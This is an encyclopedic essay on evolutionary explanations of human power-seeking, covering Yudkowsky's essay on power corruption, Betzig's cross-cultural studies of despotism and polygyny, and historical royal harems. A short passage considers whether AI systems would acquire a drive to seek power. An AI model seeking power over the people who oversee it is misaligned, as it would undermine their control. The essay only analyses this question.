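# Despotism, Reproductive Success and the Evolution of Human Power-Seeking

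## The claim that evolution made people want power

Evolutionary accounts of power-seeking try to explain why people want power over others, and why so many who get it use it for their own benefit, in terms of how power affected the number of children their ancestors had. They start from a puzzle in political history. Reformers denounce a corrupt ruling group, replace it, and some years later behave much as it did. Hypocrisy explains part of this, but some of the reformers seem to have been sincere and to have taken real risks for their beliefs, so their later conduct needs another explanation.

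Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, offered an evolutionary explanation in "Why Does Power Corrupt?" (2008). He imagines a man in an ancestral group who would leave more children if he became its leader, because a leader could take several wives and direct more of the meat to his own family. Nobody would back him if he gave this as his reason. He could lie, but people are imperfect liars. A man who honestly believes that the present leaders are corrupt, and that the group needs him in their place, doesn't have to lie, so his idealism helps him win. Once he has power, he enjoys it. He comes to think that he has earned his many wives through his labour and that his children deserve more help than others. He may still believe that he rules for everyone's good.

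Yudkowsky supposes that a long line of past men felt these things in this order, took power, abused it, and left many descendants with the same dispositions. The young man in the story does not foresee what power will do to him, and evolution has no foresight. In a follow-up the next day, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky generalized the story into a template in which people think they are doing X for some public-spirited reason Y, and when they do X, other adaptations produce a self-serving result Z. He concluded that a person's feeling that the group would gain if he seized power is poor evidence that it would, so people should refuse to cheat their way to power even when cheating looks right.

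The part about sincerity had a precedent in biology. In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, the zoologist Richard Alexander (1987) expected organisms with a long history of selection to resist any effort to reveal their interests fully to others. He also included a section on self-deception.

Yudkowsky himself offered little evidence beyond revolutions and a personal experience. A reporter had written an unfair piece about him, and while drafting his side of the story he realised that nobody could check it and felt a surge of pleasure that took some minutes to fade. He also argued that people enjoy having power over others and that this enjoyment must have an evolutionary explanation. But other explanations fit the same revolutions without requiring a special appetite for power. Ruthless people may be more likely to win power, while honest people drop out along the way. Or power may free people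 from having to compromise with equals, so that their ordinary selfishness goes unchecked. Yudkowsky conceded that his account needed revising for hunter-gatherer bands, where the other men tend to stop anyone who rises too far above them.

### Adaptations, fitness and the arithmetic of mates

Yudkowsky denied that this account requires revolutionaries to want many descendants, even secretly. His earlier essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses the example of taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. People still like them, even though many now have more sugar than is good for them. Someone deliberately trying to spread his genes would never eat a biscuit unless he was starving. The idea goes back to John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. The LessWrong Wiki's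 *Adaptation executors* quotes a passage in which they argued that natural selection cannot fit behaviour to the particular situation an organism is in. It can only spread dispositions that worked well enough on average in the past. On this reading a taste for power is like a taste for sugar, so a modern official who wants no children may still enjoy giving orders.

*Fitness* is the expected contribution of an organism or trait to later generations. Researchers usually measure it by *reproductive success*, the number of a person's children who survive to a set age. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of the ancestors who had it. A *by-product* is a side effect of something else that selection favoured. For example, blood is red because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red, and the colour itself gave no benefit. *Adaptive behaviour* is behaviour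 that raises reproductive success in the setting where it is observed, whatever its origin. An adaptation can therefore produce behaviour that is not adaptive, such as gorging on sweets in a rich country. A father who has his children vaccinated behaves adaptively, although no one evolved to vaccinate.

*Polygyny* means that one man has several wives or regular female sexual partners at once, and it can occur where the law recognises only one wife. More societies permit it than practise it widely. *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) cites a sample in which 153 of 186 societies count as polygynous. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) reports that in about half of polygynous societies, fewer than one man in twenty has a second wife. *Reproductive skew* is how unequally the members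 of one sex in a group share in reproduction. Polygyny raises skew among men. In a model from *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023), skew also rises under monogamy if some couples have far more of the resources needed to raise children than others.

The table uses an example group of ten men to show why extra mates should matter more to a man's total number of children than to a woman's. Each woman in the group raises six children unless otherwise noted.

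| Case | Children of the leading man | Children of the other nine men | Leading man compared with the male average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten women, one wife each | 6 | 6 each | 1.0 times |
| Ten women, leader has four wives | 24 | six men have 6, three have none | 4.0 times |
| Thirteen women, leader has four wives | 24 | 6 each | 3.1 times |
| Ten women, leader has four wives who raise only 4 each | 16 | six men have 6, three have none | 3.1 times |

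If one woman took four husbands instead, her own total would hardly move from six, because pregnancy and nursing set the limit.

The three men without wives are the least secure part of this arithmetic, because it assumes equal numbers of brides and grooms. Gaddy and colleagues point out that with 40 grooms and 50 brides, ten men can marry two women each and the other 30 can still marry one each. Brides outnumber grooms when women outlive men, or when men marry younger women in a growing population. Gaddy and colleagues analysed 74 national censuses. The more polygynous regions had significantly more unmarried men in their twenties in only six of them, and fewer in 34. The leading man keeps his advantage whether or not other men go unmarried, but it also shrinks because his wives and their children divide what he has. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* reports diminishing returns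 in fitness to each additional wife across 29 populations.

The idea that additional mates increase male reproduction more than female reproduction comes from experiments on fruit flies that Angus Bateman published in 1948. It fits some human populations better than others. Brown and colleagues compared how widely the number of children varies among men and among women. The ratio of male to female variance ranged from 0.79 in one population to 4.75 among the Dogon of Mali, and was reliably above one in polygynous societies but not in monogamous ones. They also warn that variance alone does not prove selection, which applies directly to claims about power. Some men may have more children than others through luck, and selection acts only if success depends on some trait.

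A count of wives is also not always a good measure of a man's opportunities, because having four wives at once affects his reproduction very differently from having four in succession. Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross (2019), in *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population*, used twenty years of records from a Pimbwe village in Tanzania, where both sexes divorce and remarry freely. Number of spouses by itself had no reliable effect on the number of children who reached the age of five. Years of marriage, with each year married to two wives counted twice, did have an effect, and it was stronger for men. For a given number of those years, men with more spouses had fewer surviving children, while women with more spouses had more.

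### Darwinian anthropology around 1979

Researchers had been asking such questions about human societies for three decades before Yudkowsky wrote. In the 1960s and early 1970s, William Hamilton, George Williams and Robert Trivers worked out how selection could act on social behaviour, including help among kin, reciprocity and the care of young. Alexander, at the University of Michigan, applied these ideas to people in a 1974 paper. Two anthropologists at Pennsylvania State University, Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons, then set out to test them on field data. Irons and Cronk give a participants' account of this history in *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*. Chagnon and Irons organised two symposia for the 1976 meeting of the American Anthropological Association, and Irven DeVore of Harvard organised two more. At the same meeting, members debated a motion to condemn "sociobiology", as the evolutionary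 study of social behaviour was then called. The motion failed narrowly after Marshall Sahlins, one of the field's fiercest critics, warned that it would make martyrs of sociobiology's supporters.

The symposia led to a 1979 book, *Evolutionary Biology and Human Social Behavior*. One of its questions was whether striving for status is a means to reproductive success. Irons gave this idea a testable form. As Turke and Betzig (1985) restate it in *Those Who Can Do*, if people actually strive for the goals their culture sets, those who reach them should have the most children. The prediction applies whatever the goal is, which could be livestock in one place and a title or a salary in another.

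Mildred Dickemann applied the approach to recorded history. In *A Little History of Darwinian History* (1992), Laura Betzig calls her the "mother" of this work for three papers, published in 1979 and 1981, on ancient India and China, medieval Europe and the Middle East. Dickemann interpreted customs such as dowry, footbinding and the seclusion of women as parts of a competition to reproduce. Betzig's own survey of despotism across societies followed in 1986. The field grew quickly. Irons and Cronk report that only one paper of this kind on traditional societies was in print in 1976, and that a 1988 count found 188.

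These researchers did not need to assume a gene or an instinct for seeking status. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, sets out the reasoning that several of them relied on. If the behaviour people learn from their culture tended to lower their fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture, so behaviour should tend to raise fitness whether people inherit it or learn it. Behavioural ecologists measured what people did and how many children they had, and set aside how far the behaviour was heritable. This was a sensible way to study adaptive behaviour, but it means much of the literature was not designed to show that a desire for power is an adaptation.

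### Four claims and the evidence they need

Set out in full, the argument from ancestral harems to present-day AI makes four claims.

1. Power raised the reproductive success of those who held it.
2. It did so for long enough, and consistently enough, for selection to act on the dispositions that lead people to power.
3. Selection therefore produced a specific drive to seek power and to abuse it.
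4. AI systems lack this drive and are safer for lacking it.

The simplest of these claims to check is that powerful men have more surviving children. Checking it requires counts of surviving children for powerful men and for other men in the same society. The number of wives and concubines is weaker evidence, because a ruler may have dozens of partners but few children who survive. The direction of cause also needs checking. Turke and Betzig found more children among salaried and high-ranking men on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, and had to ask whether large families had brought these men their wealth, jobs or rank.

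Whether the reproductive advantage of power lasted long enough to make people want it more depends on how fast selection changes a trait. Breeders estimate this with the equation R = h²S. S is the difference between the parents' average for the trait, weighted by their number of children, and the average of their whole generation. h² is the share of the variation in the trait that is due to heritable differences, and R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. If fathers exceed men in general in their appetite for power by a tenth of a standard deviation, mothers do not differ from other women, and h² is 0.3, then S, averaged over both parents, is 0.05 standard deviations and R is 0.015. Over a hundred generations, or some 2,500 to 3,000 years, the average would shift by one and a half standard deviations. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest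 that there may have been enough time.

Inconsistent selection may well be a problem for this claim. If ambition brought wives in some centuries and an early death in others, selection on ambition changes direction and the effects cancel. A man who inherits a throne can also father a hundred children with no unusual appetite for power, and selection on ambition then stays near zero however large the harem. The claim therefore needs evidence about the societies in which most human ancestors lived, and about how men in them came to power.

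It is harder to show that people evolved a specific drive for power than to show that power increased reproductive success. A drive for power here means a desire for power over others for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. People who wanted only food, safety, sex and deference, and were clever enough to see that power supplies them, would behave in much the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence that people enjoy power when it brings them nothing else, that this enjoyment develops reliably in very different cultures, and that differences in it are partly heritable. Yudkowsky's version also predicts that a person will change after gaining power, in ways he did not expect. Only a study that follows the same people before and after they gain power could test that.

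Researchers do infer, usually with care, that people evolved to want power because it helped them reproduce. von Rueden (2016) reviews studies of non-industrial populations and calls a link between men's status and their reproductive success "consistent with an evolved basis for status pursuit". That wording is about as strong as the evidence allows, since the same link would appear if a general ability, such as skill in hunting, brought men both status and children.

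The claim about AI needs a different kind of evidence. Yudkowsky called the tendency to be corrupted by power "a specific biological adaptation" and inferred that it would not arise spontaneously in a Friendly AI, his name for an AI built to have good aims. Testing that inference means finding out how AI systems acquire their dispositions, and whether anything besides this adaptation could lead them to seek power. Data on how many children emperors had can't answer either question. But the human evidence does bear on the inference in one way. If people come to want power mainly by learning what it gets them, then an AI system's lack of an evolutionary history is a much weaker reason to expect that it won't want power.

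## Despotism and polygyny compared across societies

Betzig, who took her doctorate under Chagnon, tested the link between power and reproduction across about a hundred societies, publishing a paper in 1982 and a book in 1986. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, she started from the premise that people use every form of power they have in order to reproduce. She therefore expected men who could settle conflicts in their own favour to do so, and to end up with more women and more children than other men. In *Power Begets*, a review of the book, Harrington (1987) noted that she also offered this as the reason absolute power corrupts absolutely. Her prediction requires only that people exploit whatever advantage they have, whereas Yudkowsky's story requires a sincere idealist whom power later changes.

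### Coding despotism, hierarchy and polygyny

To compare societies statistically, a researcher uses a fixed rule to turn ethnographers' and historians' descriptions into numbers, and treats each society as a single case. The choice of cases matters because neighbouring societies may resemble each other only through borrowing or common descent. To make the cases as independent as possible, Murdock and White, in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (1969), took the best-described society from each of 186 cultural provinces. They often used the earliest good description, so most of the societies are preindustrial. Betzig's codes for despotism cover 104 of the 186. She included only politically autonomous societies, which makes sense because a colonial government would usually have punished a chief who killed people at will.

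An online database of the world's cultures reproduces her rule under the title D-PLACE's *Despotic Bias in Conflict Resolution [SCCS1134]*. A society scores 1 if strength, kin or wealth bias the outcome of disputes, but not to an extreme degree. It scores 2 if one person can commit a major offence such as murder without being punished or even accused, while another may be severely punished or killed for an insult, or for nothing. The rule excludes a man's power over his slaves and household. If a ruler's control of his wives counted as despotism, a society with large harems would be despotic by definition.

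Suppose an ethnographer writes that a headman killed a neighbour and had to compensate the dead man's brothers with pigs. That society scores 1 because the headman answered for the killing, even though he may have got off more lightly than a poor man would have. If another ethnographer writes that a king had a farmer strangled for coughing in his presence, and that nobody could bring a complaint, that society scores 2. According to D-PLACE, 90 societies score 1 and only 14 score 2. The scale is crude, because a village with a bullying headman and a band with no headman both score 1.

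The subtitle of the 1982 paper, as Betzig lists it, includes two further variables, hierarchy and degree of polygyny. Hierarchy is the number of tiers of authority in a society. Harrington reports that the book's measure of polygyny was the size of the largest harem in each society.

The results supported her prediction. The biologist Kyle Summers, in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* (2005), reports that in societies with more tiers, elites were more able to kill commoners with impunity and to impose taxes and fines. He also reports a significant correlation between despotism and differential reproduction. Summers calls the two "highly correlated" in traditional societies, which is a stronger claim than statistical significance, because with about a hundred societies a correlation of only 0.2 passes the usual test.

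Some of that correlation probably comes from population size. A band of thirty people can't contain a harem of a hundred women and doesn't need four tiers of government, but a large society can have both. Hierarchy and maximum harem size would therefore rise together even if kings took no greater share of the women than headmen did. A king's share can even be far smaller: a man with four wives in a band with ten women has 40 per cent of them, while a king with a thousand wives in a country with a million women has 0.1 per cent. Yet by maximum harem size, the king's society is 250 times as polygynous. A fairer test would compare societies of similar size, or count the wives of men at every rank.

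### Leaders as paid managers

Rulers might also have more wives because their followers reward them for useful work. Summers traces the dispute to two anthropologists of the 1960s. Elman Service thought that hierarchies served the people in them, while Morton Fried thought that elites lived off everyone else's labour and used force when they had to. Later writers call Service's view managerial mutualism. As *Emergence of inequality* summarises it, a growing group needs someone to coordinate people who are not kin, catch and punish shirkers, and move food from households with a good harvest to households with a bad one. The group then produces more, and the manager gets a larger share in return for this work.

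Betzig put the question in the title of a 1988 chapter, *Redistribution: Equity or exploitation?* Her measure of despotism helps answer it. A community might give a good judge extra wives, but it is hard to see why it would reward him by letting him kill people over insults. If extreme bias and large harems go together, exploitation explains the combination better than reward for service does. Summers adds that good management may earn a man his privileges, but it can't easily explain why his son inherits them regardless of ability.

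In smaller societies, the evidence favors the paid-service view. Garfield, Syme and Hagen (2020), in *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, coded 1,212 passages about leaders in 59 mostly non-industrial societies for evidence of 109 features. Across very different cultures, they found evidence that leaders were knowledgeable, resolved conflicts, and received material and social benefits. Mating benefits were also important. The passages also contained more evidence of benefits than of costs for followers, and hunter-gatherers tended not to have leaders with coercive authority. Shamans fitted neither side of the dispute, because they used the same special knowledge to help people and to harm them.

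Models of reproductive skew show how a leader can provide a real service and exploit people at the same time. In the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp's version, which Summers reviews, a subordinate's only defence is to leave and breed alone, so the dominant individual concedes just enough to make him stay. Suppose a couple would raise four children if they moved away, but have enough food to raise six under a chief's protection. The chief can take the food for two of those children, and the couple still have no reason to leave. If desert surrounded the valley and a couple who left would raise only one child, the chief could take the food for five while doing the same work. How much he can take depends on whether people can leave, and his services set only the upper limit.

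Betzig's later work gives exit a similar role. She found that powerful men's reproductive advantage grows when the powerless cannot leave, and she connected the decline of despotism in the West with emigration. This may help explain why modern society seemed to have escaped the despotism and polygyny that her hypothesis predicted, an exception that, according to Harrington, puzzled her in 1986.

### The largest recorded numbers of children

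A harem shows only how many women a man had access to, so Betzig (2012), in *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success*, compared numbers of children. She used the range, the gap between the fewest and the most children that men in a society had. Since some men have none, the range is in practice the number fathered by the most prolific man. It was usually below ten among hunter-gatherers and reached 15 or 16 at most. Among people who herded animals or kept gardens, it went up to 80 or 85. In the first civilisations, emperors from Mesopotamia to Peru fathered hundreds. The number of children women had did not rise in the same way. Betzig concluded that reproductive skew increases as people settle down.

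Maximums are hard to compare, however, because they grow with the number of people counted. If men averaged five children and differed only by luck, with their numbers following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of chance events), the largest family in a group of 50 men would typically have 10 or 11 children. Among a million men it would typically have 19, even though the million would be no more unequal than the 50. Luck could therefore account for a good part of a difference between 8 and 16 children, but it can't produce the hundreds that emperors had, which do need harems to explain them.

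Differences in the records make the problem worse. An anthropologist who lives with foragers counts the children of the few dozen men who happen to be there, whereas the figure for an empire may be the highest in several centuries of court chronicles. Chroniclers had much more reason to record a king's children than a ploughman's, and they may also have exaggerated the number, since a large family added to a king's prestige.

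The largest number of children any man had, even if recorded accurately, is a poor measure of how a whole society shared reproduction. The variance in number of children is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 5 here, and for the men who differ only by luck the variance is also about 5. If one man in the band of 50 has 16 children, he contributes (16 − 5)²/50, or about 2.4, to the variance. An emperor with 300 children among a million men contributes (300 − 5)²/1,000,000, or about 0.09. Overall inequality in his society is noticeably higher only if many men below him also have large families, or if many others have no children. Betzig reports that variances among men rose along with ranges, but Ross and colleagues, using records from 90 populations, found that male skew hardly differed between foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers.

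If Betzig is right that the largest differences came with settled life, they are also recent. Summers dates the first complex societies to around 10,000 years ago and sees no need to suppose that selection since then gave people new propensities for despotism. He thinks older propensities probably produced new behaviour once people had stored harvests and lived in large populations. Emperors' harems would then show how people with an existing disposition can behave in extreme circumstances, but would be poor evidence of how that disposition arose.

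### Independence, silence and cause

The first difficulty with any such survey is what anthropologists call Galton's problem. If five of Betzig's fourteen despotic societies had copied their style of kingship from one neighbour, they would count as closer to one independent case than five, and with only fourteen such cases the loss would be serious. Choosing one society per cultural province reduces the problem but does not remove it, since ideas and conquerors cross provincial borders. D-PLACE lets users display the codes on family trees of languages, which helps them judge whether despotism arose many times or was passed down from a few ancestral societies.

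Ethnographers also leave things out, and Garfield and colleagues point out that something a text doesn't mention may still have been present. A writer who spends years at a royal court will probably describe both the executions and the harem, while a traveller who passes through in a week may describe neither. Such differences in thoroughness could produce a correlation between despotism and polygyny where none exists. Garfield and colleagues had two people code every passage and discuss each disagreement. They also checked whether a text's date, the amount written about a society or having a female author affected their findings, and saw little sign of it.

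The direction of causation is harder to establish. Borgerhoff Mulder (2024), in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*, describes early work in this field as coarse and mainly correlational, with little attention to how traits develop or pass between people. Power may help a man gain wives, but he can also gain power through his wives' labour, their brothers' support and the sons they raise. Alternatively, a storable harvest may support both soldiers and harems. Summers lists food storage and control of land among ten common explanations of social hierarchy, most of which do not involve reproduction.

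The cases in the survey are also societies rather than individual men, so even a firm finding that powerful positions bring many wives would not show whether the men who reached those positions had wanted power more than others did.

### Why polygyny can fall as wealth becomes more unequal

If powerful men convert resources into wives, polygyny should be most common where resources are most unequal. Ross et al.'s *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* tested this with 11,813 individual records from 29 populations and found no overall relationship. Polygyny rose with inequality among gardening societies and among herding societies, but farming societies had the most unequal wealth and the least polygyny.

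| Way of living | Inequality of wealth (0 = equal, 1 = one man owns everything) | Smallest share of men who together own half the wealth | Women whose husband marries more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.26 | 32% | 53% |
| Gardening | 0.34 | 26% | 59% |
| Herding with some farming | 0.47 | 19% | 84% |
| Farming | 0.67 | 11% | 26% |

The last column includes men who remarried after a divorce or a wife's death, which is why the foragers' figure is so high. Ross and his co-authors chose this measure because the children of successive wives also compete for their father's property.

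Their explanation starts with a woman, or her family, choosing between an unmarried poor man and a rich man who already has wives. In a simplified form of their model, the number of children raised by a man with *n* wives and *m* times a poor man's wealth is proportional to nᵃ(m/n)ᵇ. The fraction m/n is each wife's share of the wealth, and b measures how strongly that share affects the number of children. The exponent a measures how the man's total number of children changes as he adds wives, apart from the effect of dividing his wealth. If a is 1, dividing the wealth is the only disadvantage of adding wives, and a man with 100 times a poor man's wealth can attract 100 wives before the next woman would do better with a poor man. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, he can attract only ten, the square root of 100.

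Two hypothetical populations each have a hundred men and a hundred women. In the first, 25 men have four times a poor man's wealth and can attract two wives each, so 50 women share a husband. In the second, one man has a hundred times a poor man's wealth and attracts ten wives, so only ten women share a husband. The rich own the same total in both populations, and wealth is more unequal in the second, yet polygyny is much less common there. Betzig's measure would rank the second population higher, because its largest harem is ten and the first's is two. As wealth becomes concentrated among fewer men, the biggest harems can therefore grow while most of the population moves towards monogamy. Ross and his co-authors mention ancient Greece and Rome as examples, where up to two-thirds of the people, counting slaves, owned almost nothing.

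The exponent for additional wives was reliably below 1 in 25 of the 29 populations. Wealth itself had little effect on the number of children each wife raised, with an average estimate for b of only 0.08, so rich men gained mainly by marrying more often. It is unclear from the data why extra wives brought less than proportional gains. A husband may have too little time for each wife, wives may quarrel or refuse to cooperate, and guarding many wives from unmarried men is difficult. Infection is another possible cause. If 7 per cent of women carry a disease that makes people infertile, a man with ten wives has a 52 per cent chance that at least one of them carries it, and he may pass it to the rest.

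The evidence on farmers is thin. It comes from four populations, in Bangladesh, England, Germany and Poland, none of them earlier than the 1700s, and the three European ones had long lived under laws and churches that forbade a second wife. Ross and his co-authors accept that such norms may operate alongside the mechanism they propose. They also had to measure wealth differently from place to place, using body weight for most of the foragers. The model assumes that a rich man has to make marriage attractive to women. A ruler who can kill without punishment may simply take them. Their other options then no longer limit the size of his harem, although disease and his limited time still limit how many children it produces.

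## Harems and royal children in the historical record

Early kings simply took many of the women in their harems. Betzig's 1993 chapter, *Sex, Succession, and Stratification in the First Six Civilizations*, examines how they did so in Mesopotamia, Egypt, India, China, Mexico and Peru. Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, assembled further cases in a chapter of Morris and Scheidel's *The Dynamics of Ancient Empires* (2009). Unlike codes for whole societies, historical records sometimes give the number of children a particular king had and the arrangements that made that number possible.

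### How kings acquired and guarded women

War was one source of women. At Mari, a city on the Euphrates in what is now Syria, the number of women in the palace rose from 44 under one king to 232 under Zimri-Lim, partly because he had captured the city of Kahat. He wrote to his queen asking her to pick out about thirty weavers for the harem who had no blemish from their toenails to their hair, then wrote again to say he would choose them himself. After conquering Egypt in 671 BCE, the Assyrian king Esarhaddon carried off its ruler's whole harem.

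Rulers also obtained women as tribute. The pharaoh Amenhotep III told a vassal prince in Palestine to send him very beautiful women, none of them with a shrill voice. The Inca state collected girls between eight and ten years old and sorted them by birth, looks and skill. Some of the most beautiful became the emperor's secondary wives, after years of weaving and preparing food. He gave others as rewards to the chiefs who kept him in power. Guaman Poma de Ayala, an Andean chronicler, wrote in 1613 that a principal noble was allowed fifty women, a provincial governor twenty and a minor chief between three and fifteen. He was writing some eighty years after the Spanish conquest, and these official allowances may have differed from the number of women nobles actually had.

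A king could not watch hundreds of women himself, so he relied on locked quarters and eunuchs. Babylonia's yearly tribute to the Persian court reportedly included 500 castrated boys. More than two thousand years later, Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834, restricted access to his harem in a similar way. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* (Saadat, 2024) reports that the only males who could enter were the king, his sons, boys who still lived there with their mothers, and men castrated before puberty.

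Court ladies in Western Zhou China also recorded the menstrual cycles of the king's wives and concubines and scheduled their visits to him. The king had one queen, three consorts, nine wives of the second rank, 27 of the third and 81 concubines. Each rank is three times as large as the one above it, so the numbers look more like a ritual ideal than an actual count.

Most children born in a harem did not inherit the throne or much else. Among the Incas, the queen, often a close relative of the emperor, bore the legitimate heirs, and most concubines' children took their mother's status. Ancient authors credited Artaxerxes II of Persia with 115 sons by concubines and only three legitimate ones. They also claimed that his successor, Artaxerxes III, killed fifty or eighty of his brothers when their father died, so a single succession could greatly reduce the number of a ruler's surviving children.

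Scheidel interprets this as a mixed strategy in which a king kept his estate together by having few heirs, and had many other children in whom he invested little. The reviewer of *The Dynamics of Ancient Empires* (2009) for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* objected that Scheidel argues so abstractly that his conclusion hardly differs from his premise. This criticism of the mixed strategy is fair, because the theory fits a king with a hundred sons, who has many children, as well as a king with three, who concentrates his wealth on a few. To test the theory, one would need to predict which kings would have many sons and which would have few before looking at their families.

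### What the numbers rest on

The figures for royal families come from very different kinds of record. Ramses II of Egypt had about ninety children, many of them named in carvings he commissioned for his temples. The carvings date from his lifetime, but he controlled what they recorded. The figure of 115 sons for Artaxerxes II comes from Greek and Roman writers, some of whom lived centuries later and liked stories about decadent eastern kings. Scheidel defends the general picture these writers give by comparing it with records from inside the empires. For example, a Babylonian chronicle reports that captive women from Sidon entered the king's palace in the 340s BCE. This makes the practice believable but doesn't confirm any of the reported totals.

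Reported harem sizes are even less reliable. The Persian king Khosrow II had 12,000 women according to some sources, and 3,000 concubines plus thousands of servants and musicians according to others. A king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, supposedly had 3,333 wives, clearly a symbolic number. The women in a palace also included weavers, singers and cooks, and there is usually no way to tell how many of the women had sex with the king.

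Fath-Ali Shah's may be the best documented of the three cases. Two nineteenth-century court historians reported that he had 260 children, of whom 101 were alive when he died. Their figures are so alike that one historian may have copied the other, or both may have used the same list. One of them recorded 157 of his wives. On these figures, each recorded wife had an average of 1.7 children, 0.6 of whom outlived the shah. Jakob Polak, an Austrian physician at a later shah's court, thought that two or fewer of every six children born in Persia survived. If so, being in the harem considerably reduced a woman's own reproduction, even though it greatly increased the shah's. Royal wealth also seems to have done little to keep his children alive, since 61 per cent of them died before he did. The comparison is rough, because some of his children died as adults.

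Chroniclers also paid less attention to girls. James Morier, a British traveller, counted 65 sons early in the reign and wrote that nobody knew how many daughters there were. Saadat estimates that between 58 and 65 per cent of the shah's children were boys, and suggests biological causes such as high testosterone. But the records would show the same imbalance if chroniclers left out daughters, especially daughters who died young.

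### Moulay Ismail of Morocco

Evolutionary psychology textbooks often use Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, to illustrate how many children a man can have. Guinness World Records credited him with 888. In the 1990s, the psychologist Dorothy Einon argued that this was biologically unlikely. According to *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014), she assumed that, given how long sperm survive, intercourse at a random time has only a 12.5 per cent chance of falling in a woman's fertile period. She also assumed that 8 per cent of women are infertile, that intercourse in the fertile period leads to conception 58 per cent of the time, and that 15 to 20 per cent of pregnancies fail.

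Multiplying these figures gives roughly one birth for every 18 acts of intercourse. To father 888 children, the sultan would have needed to have sex about 16,000 times, or more than once a day for forty years, including when he was ill or on campaign. Scheidel, citing similar constraints, thought he was unlikely to have fathered more than 200 to 400 live-born children.

Gould replied to Einon in 2000 that several of her figures were wrong. She had treated the length of the sultan's reign as the length of his life. Sperm survive about twice as long as she assumed, most cycles in women between 25 and 39 are fertile, and only about 5 per cent of pregnancies fail after the first fortnight. The effects of these errors multiply. If the fertile period is twice as long, for instance, the same amount of intercourse produces twice as many children.

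Oberzaucher and Grammer tried to settle the question with a computer simulation. They based their target number of children on a report by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited Morocco in 1704 and wrote that the sultan had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Busnot also reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. Oberzaucher and Grammer added the number of girls expected alongside 600 boys and arrived at 1,171 children in 32 years, or one every ten days.

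The simulated sultan has 504 women, each at a random point in her cycle. He avoids menstruating women, and in some versions he tends to choose women near ovulation because they look more attractive. A woman who conceives leaves the pool for 18 months of pregnancy and nursing. Some pregnancies fail, and some children die. The chance that intercourse leads to conception depends on the day of the woman's cycle, and the simulation takes it from one of three data sets. Two come from couples whom researchers followed over time. The third, which Wolfgang Jöchle published in 1973, comes from German soldiers' wives whose husbands were briefly home between postings, and from pregnancies after rape. Jöchle thought that rare intercourse and strong emotion might trigger ovulation.

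| Data on conception | Acts of intercourse per day needed for 1,171 children | Children in 32 years at one act per day | The same, if sperm quality falls with age and he can't tell who is fertile | Number of women beyond which he has no more children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and Weinberg | 1.43 | 802 | 415 | 70 |
| Barrett and Marshall | 1.63 | 713 | 367 | 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 1,387 | 898 | 110 |

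Oberzaucher and Grammer conclude that the reports could be true, but their results support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. If the sultan has sex once a day, he reaches 1,171 children only with Jöchle's data, and even then he falls short if his sperm quality declines with age. They think Jöchle's data fit the harem best because each concubine saw the sultan rarely. But ovulation in women normally follows its own cycle, and data on wartime wives and rape victims are a poor basis for concluding otherwise. With the other two sets of data and the less generous assumptions, he would need to have sex about three times a day for 32 years.

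The historical figures also conflict. Saadat cites a different count, which Guinness also traces to Busnot, of 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703. If this count is right, midwives did not kill most of the concubines' daughters, because four wives could not have had 342 daughters. If midwives did kill them, only a little over 600 of the supposed 1,171 children survived birth. A simulation can show that a number is biologically possible, but not that anybody counted correctly. It also assumes that the children were his. According to Busnot, he tried to ensure this by strangling or mutilating women he suspected of adultery and executing men for looking at them.

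The sultan still probably had hundreds of children. Even Scheidel's lower figure of 200 is dozens of times what an ordinary man could expect. The simulation also casts doubt on harem size as a measure of reproduction. In it, the sultan's own time becomes the limit beyond about 110 women, so the other 400 add nothing to his number of children. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that keeping them may have deprived other men of wives. The extra women may also have been a display of wealth, or hostages for their families' loyalty.

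### Rome: one wife and many slaves

Roman emperors had no official harem. A Roman man could have only one wife, and marrying a second ended the first marriage. In two 1992 papers, *Roman Polygyny* and *Roman Monogamy*, Betzig argued that mating was still polygynous despite this rule, mainly because rich men had sex with their slaves.

The most colourful evidence comes from ancient biographers such as Suetonius, who described emperors seducing or abducting large numbers of women. They often wrote after an emperor's dynasty had fallen, and sexual excess was a standard accusation against a bad ruler. Scheidel (2011), in *Monogamy and Polygamy*, allows for a great deal of exaggeration but points out that such behaviour would match what kings did in other early empires. The comparison makes the stories more plausible, but it can't show that Rome followed the same pattern, because whether Rome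 was an exception is the point in dispute.

Roman law is better evidence. A married man who had sex with his own slave did not commit adultery. The philosopher Musonius Rufus criticised such men and complained that some people saw nothing wrong with it. An owner normally had to wait until a slave was thirty before freeing him or her with full rights, but the law made exceptions for the owner's own children and for a woman he intended to marry. Legislators probably wrote these exceptions because some owners did have children with their slaves or marry them, but the exceptions don't show how common this was.

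Thousands of epitaphs commemorate slaves and former slaves, including many born in their owner's house, but they don't show how many were the owner's children. A slave had no father in Roman law, and epitaphs rarely identify one. The historian Ronald Syme also found remarkably little evidence of aristocrats' illegitimate children, which he attributed to a code of silence. In an abstract posted in *Ancient Empires and Sexual Exploitation* (Roman Times, 2004), Scheidel goes further, treating the lack of evidence as a strong sign of how efficiently the elite separated acknowledged children from the rest. This argument is weak, because there would be just as little evidence if there had been few such children.

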